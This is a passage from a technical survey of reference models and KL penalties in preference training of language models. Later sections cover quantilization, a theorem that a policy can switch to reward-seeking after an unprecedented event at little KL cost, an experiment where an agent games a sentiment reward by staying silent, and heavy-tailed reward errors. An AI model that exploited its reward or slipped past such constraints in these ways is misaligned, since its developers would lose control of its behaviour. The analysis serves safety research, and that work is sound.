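These results don't contradict the much larger gains from TR-DPO, because the experiments differ. An average that keeps 99.5% of its old value trails the policy by about 200 updates, while TR-DPO's reference trails by less than one, so the average behaves much more like a fixed reference. The tasks here also have definite answers, while AlpacaEval 2 scores depend on a judge's preferences. TUR-DPO's extra reward and weighting may already provide some of the benefit of a moving reference. Still, the difference in gains is a reason not to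 expect an EMA reference to add nine points in general.

### Moving averages in reinforcement learning

Elastic Reset (2023), an earlier method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, keeps the KL penalty's reference fixed. At intervals it resets the policy to a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters, then resets that average to the starting model. This undoes some of the policy's drift.

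WARP (2024) uses a moving average as the reference. It trains several policies this way, merges their parameters, and moves the result part way back towards the starting model before the next round. This last step plays a similar role to the weight λ by limiting how much drift from the starting model can build up.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, applied the idea to reasoning models. Their method, EMA-PG, combines an EMA reference with a new way of estimating the KL penalty. The reference update is

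new reference = η × old reference + (1 − η) × policy,

so η = 1 gives a fixed reference. The update takes no extra memory, since training with a KL penalty already stores a second model.

They also worked out when the combination is stable. Let the lag be the difference between the policy's parameters and the reference's in some direction, g the push from the reward, ℓ the learning rate, and f the sensitivity of the model's outputs to a change in that direction. For small lags, the pull of the KL penalty is about βf times the lag. Each step then gives

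new lag = (η − ℓβf) × lag + ℓg.

The lag stays bounded if the factor in parentheses is between −1 and 1, which requires ℓβf < 1 + η in the most sensitive direction. When ℓβf is between η and 1 + η, the lag oscillates but settles, and when ℓβf is above 1 + η, the lag grows without limit. At η = 0.99 the threshold is 1.99, compared with 2 for a fixed reference, so a slow average has almost no effect on stability.

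Moving the reference has a large effect on where the policy goes. With a steady push and a fixed reference, the policy stops at a lag of g/(βf), where the penalty balances the reward. With an EMA reference, the lag settles at ℓg/(1 − η + ℓβf), but the policy and the reference both keep moving. Their speed is a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + ℓβf) of what it would be without a penalty. At η = 0.99 and ℓβf = 0.01, the penalty halves the speed. An EMA reference therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far. Both results assume that g and f change slowly, which is reasonable over a short stretch of training but not over a whole run.

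### How much of EMA-PG's gain comes from the reference

Top-k KL, a new estimator, computes the penalty exactly for the k most likely next tokens and estimates the rest from a sample, whereas GRPO estimates the whole penalty from the single token the policy sampled. With k = 32, the new estimate is much less noisy than GRPO's and needs little extra memory.

Zhang and Ba tested the two changes in stages on Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained to answer questions with a search engine. The table gives accuracy in percent.

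| Training | HotpotQA | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| GRPO, EMA reference | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| EMA reference, Top-k reverse KL | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| The same with an extra spreading term | 45.6 | 42.5 |
| EMA reference, Top-k forward KL | 45.8 | 42.3 |

EMA-PG raised HotpotQA performance from 29.7 to 45.8, and the EMA reference alone accounted for 4.8 of those 16.1 points. It also accounted for about a third of the average gain. The rest came after the estimator was changed, but estimating reverse KL more precisely added only another 1.6 points on average. The large jump required either forward KL or a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others. Forward KL also kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training, so much of EMA-PG's advantage on these tasks may come from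 preserving variety in the next token.

On mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench and from 50.3% to 52.8% on average over six benchmarks. Zhang and Ba attribute these gains to the EMA reference when discussing the experiment, but in the abstract they credit the two techniques together. The search results therefore better isolate the reference's effect. In separate tests with the new estimator, an EMA reference also beat a fixed one. The best setting was η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps, which puts the reference roughly a thousand steps behind the policy.

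WARP averaged only 10.6% on the search tasks. Zhang and Ba blame its penalty, which subtracts the log ratio for the whole response from the reward and so penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. They recommend applying the penalty to each token separately in the loss. Their advice conflicts with experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which the whole-response penalty gave better results on mathematics than GRPO's version. WARP's score was close to the untrained model's, which suggests that it had barely begun to learn the task. Both methods use a moving reference, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of moving it.

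### Carrying errors from round to round

A moving reference preserves mistakes as well as progress. Fu and Xue (2026) studied this in *TPMM-DPO* with iterative DPO, where each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds at β = 0.1. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a separate reward model chose the better response in each pair, and they flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to the supervised model's. In the last two columns, the reference is a weighted average of the parameters of past policies.

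| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Latest policy, round 2 | Latest policy, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

When 70% of the labels are wrong, each round trains the model towards the worse responses and the next round starts from the result, so the formula for K exact rounds predicts the steady decline. The formula doesn't explain the drop in round 3 with 10% of labels flipped, because random flips at that rate weaken the signal without reversing it, and three exact rounds would still favor the better responses. That drop may occur because a large network can memorize individual wrong labels, and the memorized errors then carry over into the next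 round's reference. Consistent with this, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1% between rounds 2 and 3.

The merged reference avoided most of the decline. Fu and Xue learned the averaging weights from preference data, with a term that discouraged putting all the weight on one policy. With 10% of labels flipped, a plain average reached 63.7% in round 3, while the average with learned weights reached 68.4%.

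Part of the merged reference's benefit may come from a stronger penalty. If the average includes the supervised model and behaves like a geometric mixture, three rounds with a plain average move the exact optimum as far as 1.8 rounds with the latest policy as the reference. That is equivalent to a single round at β = 0.055, compared with β = 0.033 for three rounds with the latest policy. The merged reference also won by seven points when no labels were flipped, so its advantage isn't specific to noisy labels. Iterative DPO with a larger β would have been a useful control.

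### When the reference loses its own ability

The KL penalty can protect the policy from degenerate output only if the reference gives such output a low probability. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that a moving reference can lose this property. They used a version of DPO designed for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. When they copied the policy into the reference every 32 training steps, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. In their explanation, the reference drifted away from the pretrained model and could no longer constrain training properly, so the policy degenerated along with it.

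To solve this, they estimated how far the reference had diverged from the pretrained model by comparing how well each removed noise from a sample of preferred images, and froze the reference once the divergence passed a threshold. The scores below are average win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to five automatic measures of image quality.

| Training | Average win rate |
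|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 69.4% |
| Fixed reference, smaller β | 69.5% |
| Reference returns to the pretrained model at the threshold | 69.6% |
| Reference moves, then freezes at the threshold | 76.8% |
| The same, with two changes to how training weights the noise levels | 78.8% |

Freezing the reference worked, but returning to the pretrained model hardly helped. Like the guide in Pre-DPO, the frozen reference seems to help mostly because it is a better model that is still close to the original. Cutting β to a fifth also had almost no effect, although in exact theory it is equivalent to a few updates of the reference. Likewise, lowering β in the Pythia experiments did not reproduce the benefit of moving the reference. Both experiments used DPO-style losses on fixed data, where the reference also determines how much weight each pair gets.

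Images differ from text in many ways, and the frequent reference updates that ruined the diffusion model worked well for Llama 3. But for text too, how much the reference can safely move depends on the model, and checking the reference directly takes little compute.

### Periodic replacement in reasoning recipes

Several published recipes for reasoning models replace the reference at intervals. DeepSeek-R1's training replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy and also resets the optimizer's state. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) updates the reference either at fixed step intervals or when the average divergence per token exceeds a target.

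The reason to move the reference is that a fixed one eventually holds back a model that has learned to reason in a new way. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.3, one round of exact optimization raises a success rate of 0.1% to only 2.7%. Resetting the reference to the new model after each round would raise the rate to 44% in the second round and 96% in the third. The reference has to move, or β has to fall, before the model can learn to solve such problems reliably.

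In theory, if each round of training reaches its exact optimum, replacing the reference many times leaves very little of the original penalty. A run of 10,000 steps that replaces the reference every 400 steps has 25 rounds, so a β of 0.001 would act like a β of 0.00004 measured from the starting model. After that many replacements, the penalty mainly prevents sudden changes.

It is hard to say how much replacing the reference contributes. The recipe by Zhang and colleagues reached 52% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while DAPO peaked at 47% under the same conditions. But their recipe also changed the form of the penalty and the clipping rule, and the comparison did not isolate the effect of the replacements.

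### Tied answers under a moving reference

When training is exact, equally rewarded answers keep the probability ratio they had under the starting model, regardless of the number of rounds and whether the reference is the latest policy or a mixture. Moving the reference therefore neither reduces nor increases the preference inherited from the starting model for some of these answers over others.

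Typicality bias violates the first condition. If raters prefer text that is more likely under the starting model π₀, the bias enters the reward in every round, and after K rounds the exponent on π₀ is 1 + Kκ/β. For 200-token responses, with κ at roughly 0.003 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.03 after one round, 1.15 after five and 2.5 after fifty. If two equally good answers start with a probability ratio of 2.8 to 1, the ratio grows to 2.9, 3.3 and 13 to 1 respectively. A mixture with λ = 0.2 would limit the exponent to 1.15 and the ratio to 3.3 to 1.

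Inexact training breaks the second condition. Suppose each round randomly shifts the log ratio between two tied answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a fixed reference, the optimum stays at the original ratio. If the shifted policy becomes the reference, the optimum moves to the shifted ratio, and the next round has no tendency to undo the shift. The shifts then add up like a random walk, and after 25 rounds the total shift has a standard deviation of 2.5, a factor of 12 in the ratio. With a mixture, each round removes a fraction λ of the accumulated shift. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.83, a factor of 2.3.

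The shifts may not be purely random, because the feedback Sinha and colleagues describe tends to widen any existing lead. If each round widened the log ratio by 10%, a ratio of 2.8 would grow to about 14 after ten rounds under a moving reference. With the same mixture, it would level off at 6.6.

Moving the reference may also have an advantage. Ten rounds at β = 0.3 have the same exact target as one round at β = 0.03, but within each round the penalty for dropping an answer is ten times as large. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives only the first correct answer loses about 0.09 of the objective at β = 0.3 and 0.009 at β = 0.03. Several rounds with a strong penalty could therefore lose fewer answers than one long run with a weak penalty, although any answer lost is lost permanently. Which effect is larger depends on how much error each round adds.

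These arguments rest on simplified models of training, and the experiments test them only indirectly. In Zhang and Ba's mathematics runs, the EMA reference raised both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts. That is mild evidence against a serious loss of variety, at least compared with a fixed reference under a weak penalty, which itself only slightly protects variety among equally good answers. But a model can solve more problems in 16 attempts while using fewer methods on each, and neither Zhang and Ba nor Gorbatovski and colleagues tracked the ratio between equally good answers.

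The task in which a model must produce either 1 or 2 would test the argument directly, because both answers earn the same reward and their ratio is easy to measure after each round. The penalty would have to be strong enough for a fixed reference to preserve both numbers, and almost none of the earlier runs with an ordinary KL penalty preserved both. If the argument is right, the ratio should wander further with each round when the latest policy is the reference, and stay within a limited range when the reference includes the starting model.

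## What should the reference encode?

Mixing the starting model back into a moving reference keeps the ratio of probabilities between equally preferred answers close to what it was in the starting model. This helps only if that ratio is worth keeping, and researchers disagree about what the reference's probabilities should represent. Some treat them as a prior belief about text, and some as a way to limit how far training changes the model. Others want them to represent normal behavior or the views of a population.

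### A prior over text

On the Bayesian reading, the reference represents the developer's beliefs about good text before any feedback, and the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward. Korbak and colleagues value this reading because it separates choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. For a rule such as never cursing, the target is the reference with all responses that contain curses removed, and the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities.

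They argue mainly that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works because it matches a distribution. Reinforcement learning degenerates without a distribution to match, while generative distributional control, which trains a model towards a target distribution without maximizing a reward, gets results comparable to training with a KL penalty. This is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it doesn't show that pretraining text should supply the prior.

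Bayes' rule, taken literally, also restricts the choice of reference, because each piece of evidence should count only once. A supervised model is an acceptable prior if it was trained on responses separate from the preference data. Using a model already trained on the same preference pairs, like the guide in Pre-DPO, double-counts those pairs. A moving reference is legitimate if every round brings new comparisons. Typicality bias also causes double counting, because raters who reward familiar text count the prior again as evidence.

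Few training runs meet this standard. Since exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, the evidence has a thousand times as much weight at β = 0.001 as at β = 1. With so small a β, the prior has little effect except on how probability is divided among answers with nearly equal rewards.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives limited guidance on settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain why, as Bai and colleagues observed, the average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the optimum does give this relation when rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, the optimum raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL).

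### A brake on training

The opposing view is that the penalty is a practical device, and that a policy with no randomness can be exactly right. For example, someone who asks for the shortest path through a maze wants that path, not a sample of short ones. Korbak and colleagues accept that translation and summarization may need only one best output, but they argue that a full distribution still helps because it shows how uncertain the model is. They add that a model's single most likely output is often poor, and that methods that compare many samples can do much better.

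On the practical view, the reward should include variety if users want it. Suppose a developer draws two independent answers to each prompt and gives one point for each distinct correct answer. A policy that gives the first correct answer with probability q and the second otherwise earns 1 + 2q(1 − q) points on average. This average is 1.39 at the 2.8-to-1 ratio from the three-answer example and peaks at 1.5 with an even split. Maximizing this reward therefore spreads the probability evenly without a reference, if the developer can tell when two answers are really different.

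Defenders of the prior doubt that any reward will capture everything people care about. Pretraining text already contains knowledge, rules of reasoning and values, so a reward that only adjusts this distribution has less to specify and only has to be accurate on fairly ordinary text. Staying close to the data is a goal in itself for someone who wants a predictor of text, conditioned on the feedback, but only a means to good decisions for someone who wants a decision-maker. Much of the disagreement is about which of these a language model should be and how good its reward can become.

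The two sides can agree that changing the reference is mathematically equivalent to changing the reward. They disagree about where the developer should state a preference. With a bonus for distinct answers, the developer states the goal explicitly, while a broader reference gives a similar bonus to any rare answer.

Results from training fit the practical view fairly well. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most common guard against over-optimizing a reward model, and says that many other regularizers are dropped in the next generation of models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL distance but not the true reward. Stopping training at that distance gave as much true reward. When a verifier supplies the reward, the penalty can be removed. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B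 at β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated.

None of this guarantees diversity. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* finds that many common algorithms reduce entropy as they train, and proposes controlling it by modifying the advantages or the clipping rule. Models trained this way stayed diverse and performed better. This supports handling diversity in the objective, although token entropy is an imperfect measure of variety in ideas.

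### Normal behavior as safe behavior

A third view treats the reference as a record of what a trusted person or system would ordinarily do. Its clearest form is quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor and summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. At q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of what the base would do.

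The safety guarantee holds because restricting the base to its top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base's, however wrong the utility estimate is. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the base's expected harm. *explained simply quantilizers* mentions a simpler approximation, which is to sample N actions and keep the best. That multiplies the probability of any action by at most N.

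A limit on KL divergence constrains rare events much less tightly than a quantilizer does. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the reference. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) has q = e⁻¹⁰, so it gives that response a probability of at most 2.2%. Another policy with the same divergence can give it 76%, because KL averages the log probability ratio over responses and so allows a very large ratio for one of them.

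Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee requires two conditions. The base must behave acceptably on average in the respects that the stated reward leaves out, and the stated reward must not underestimate true performance by more than a known amount. Without the second condition, the base can be acceptable on average and still include terrible actions. If 1% of actions carry a hidden loss of 1,000 and the rest a hidden gain of about 10, the base is roughly harmless on average, but a 0.01-quantilizer might choose only the harmful 1%. When the underestimate has no limit, plain imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

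Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards, and they beat ordinary reward maximizers in all three. Only the 0.01-quantilizer on Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The theory covers exact quantilizers, while the experiments trained networks on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games.

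Taylor's analysis also shows that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a policy quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10¹⁰. A language model would therefore have to quantilize whole responses or whole tasks. The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. Pretraining text includes insults and bad advice, so the fact that a response is common there is weak evidence that it is safe.

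The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly constrains plans, so a model can exploit its reward while still writing fluently. The arithmetic supports this. If a model always follows a plan that has 1% probability under the reference, and every later sentence is ordinary given the plan, the divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, which is a penalty of 0.23 units of reward at β = 0.05. The penalty for writing 200 tokens of gibberish at 5 nats each is 50 units.

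### When the reference only imitates the trusted policy

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model only predicts what trusted people would do, and that keeping a policy close to the prediction doesn't guarantee keeping it close to the people. Suppose the reference matches the people almost perfectly but gives a 0.5% probability to an action they never take, and the policy is identical to the reference. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is zero and the people's divergence from the reference is tiny, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

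Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and favors short programs. The argument takes four steps:

1. Take any program that explains the demonstrations, and add an instruction to pursue reward once some event happens that has never happened before.
2. Until that event, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favor the original.
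3. The imitator must therefore keep giving the altered program a weight that depends only on the length of the addition. A 20-bit addition leaves it with about a millionth of the original's weight.
4. When the event occurs, a policy can switch to pursuing reward for a single cost of about 14 nats, however long it then continues.

More demonstrations barely help. They make simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A different distance would not obviously be better either. Under a limit on total variation, the sum of absolute differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed utility, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

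The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. The result matters if near-maximal reward requires bad behavior and the agent is capable enough to discover that behavior. The ideal imitator also cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model.

In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, played the student and also served as the reference. The agent had a hard limit on KL divergence, rather than a penalty, of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its KL budget at the start, after which continued silence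 added little to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, it moved partway to the same behavior.

GPT-3.5 rated the pretrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who stays silent in this way, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the pretrained model. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget the same, the agent was silent at least as often, so total divergence matters more than divergence per token.

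The experiment is small, with three usable runs per budget, and its reward was deliberately poor. It confirms that an agent can redirect a reference to a simple behavior with little KL divergence, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple, because silence earned high reward only through a quirk of the sentiment model. Still, budgets of 10 or 20 nats are small compared with the 100 nats of the 10,000-token solution in the earlier example.

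Their remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If two models give the three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.25, 0.70, 0.05, the pessimistic reference gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05, with a 45% chance of asking. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, this reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy's divergence from the demonstrator is no greater than its divergence from the reference.

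This is a stricter version of the veto in a geometric mixture, and it likewise suppresses good answers to which only one model gives high probability. Cohen and colleagues could not test the reference because they have no practical way to compute it, and they acknowledge that it may keep a system from surpassing its demonstrators.

### Rewards with extreme errors

Even a perfectly trustworthy reference may not be enough if the reward is sometimes wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true utility plus an error. It considers the case where the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

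A policy can then earn a high average reward while staying close to the reference. Suppose the reference exceeds a reward of t with probability t⁻³. A policy that raises this probability to 10/t gains at least about 10 units of average reward. At t = 1,000, it alters 1% of its responses and diverges from the reference by 0.15 nats; at t = 1,000,000, it alters one in 100,000 and diverges by 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would take at least 50 nats. As t grows, almost every response stays the same, so if utility itself is light-tailed, average utility ends up no higher than the reference's.

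The opposite result holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. In that case, if utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which mediocre responses have large random errors and excellent ones have none. Selecting for very high measured reward then picks mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive.

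They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens, and tested the larger one on responses from a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, though one result on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for token sequences that get undeservedly high rewards from the larger model found only extremely improbable sequences with small rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

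Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely with those models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences. It can't happen when a verifier gives rewards of 0 or 1, because those rewards have no tail. But light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues still saw true quality fall as training went on. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, because whatever produces a large error also tends to make the response bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked.

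Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply by changing the divergence. The Rényi divergence of order α is

log[Σ π^α π_ref^(1−α)] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits. In the example above, the order-2 divergence is 11.5 at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so the policy can no longer keep the divergence small by making its change rarer. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In its experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher orders limited extreme scores better than KL and kept the measured reward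 closer to a trusted one.

However, a Rényi penalty of any finite order above 1 does not improve diversity. It is an increasing function of an f-divergence, so training still multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, which preserves their ratio under the reference.

### A portrait of a population

The reference could instead represent the range of opinions and styles in a population. This is appealing partly because the reward represents people poorly. Korbak and colleagues note that most studies recruited raters only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that raters may favor particular varieties of language. Raters also disagree with each other, giving the same judgement 68% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' study and 72% of the time in Ouyang and colleagues' study.

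Pretraining text covers many more people, but it represents them in proportion to how much they write. Suppose 30% of a population holds a view and writes five times as much per person as everyone else. They then produce 68% of the text. Copying, translation and the choice of websites distort the proportions further. A supervised reference replaces these authors with whoever wrote the example responses, which may be a small group of contractors or another model.

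Even a reference that accurately represents a population's views can lead training to exaggerate the majority view, because the preference data reflect the same population. If 70% of people favor one answer and both the reference and the reward reflect this, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives that answer 84% of the time. This resembles preference collapse but is milder, and a smaller β makes it worse. The split should be encoded only once, either in the reference, with a reward that treats both views as equal, or in the reward, with an even reference, as in the proportional version of Soft Preference Learning.

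Whether an answer's frequency is a good measure of its quality depends on the question. If a problem has one right answer and people make different mistakes, the most common answer is probably right, which is why majority voting among samples can raise accuracy. If people share a misconception, the common answer is wrong. If many answers are good, as with jokes or names for a character, frequency mostly shows which ones people have seen before. A developer might therefore want a reference that matches how often people give each answer for a survey, and one that spreads probability evenly across good answers for a request for ideas.

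### Fluency and evenness over meanings

These aims conflict most directly over rare responses. A developer concerned about safety wants the reference to keep them rare, because its low probabilities don't distinguish good ideas from dangerous ones. Someone who wants varied ideas needs some of these responses to become common. The same tension exists within a single answer, since good writing depends on the reference giving some token sequences much higher probability than others.

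Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and the reference gives A 90% of the time. Each answer has one fluent wording, which gets 99% of that answer's probability, and 1,000 garbled wordings, which share the remaining 1%. Suppose also that the reward is the same for fluent and garbled wordings, as when a program checks only the final answer. The table shows the optimum when the developer raises the reference's probability for each whole response to the power γ.

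| Exponent γ | Share of answer A | Share of garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 99.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |

No row is both fluent and fair, because the exponent multiplies every log ratio by the same number. A row with both properties would need the log ratio between A and B to shrink to zero while the one between fluent and garbled wordings stayed large. A reward that penalized garbling would help, but the developer would then be relying on the reward to keep the output fluent, which was part of the reference's purpose.

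Separating the aims takes two exponents. If m is the meaning of response y, the reference's probability factors into the chance of the meaning and the chance of the wording given that meaning, and the developer can build

μ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(m | x)^a × π_ref(y | m, x)^b.

With a = 0 and b = 1, A and B have 50% each and garbled text stays at 1%. Changing the reference this way is equivalent to keeping the old one and adding a bonus of −β log π_ref(m | x) to the reward. At β = 0.5, B's bonus is 1.10 larger than A's.

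Methods that aim for evenness usually define it over something easier to count than meanings. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri et al.) proves that, in one version of its method, training converges to a policy that samples all optimal actions uniformly. If an action is a whole response, that policy favors meanings with more acceptable wordings, as MARA's target does.

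An even reference over meanings raises the probability of wrong meanings as well as right ones. In the three-answer example, it would give the wrong answer a probability of one third before the reward has any effect, so it needs a reliable reward and a fairly weak penalty. Estimating how often the reference expresses a rare meaning can also take thousands of samples per prompt.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one meaning. If jokes about cars fall into two kinds, flat tires and traffic, each gets half the probability. If the developer splits flat tires into slow punctures and blowouts, jokes about tires get two thirds. The developer can't tell which division is right from the reference's probabilities, because the answer depends on which differences matter to the people who will read the answers.
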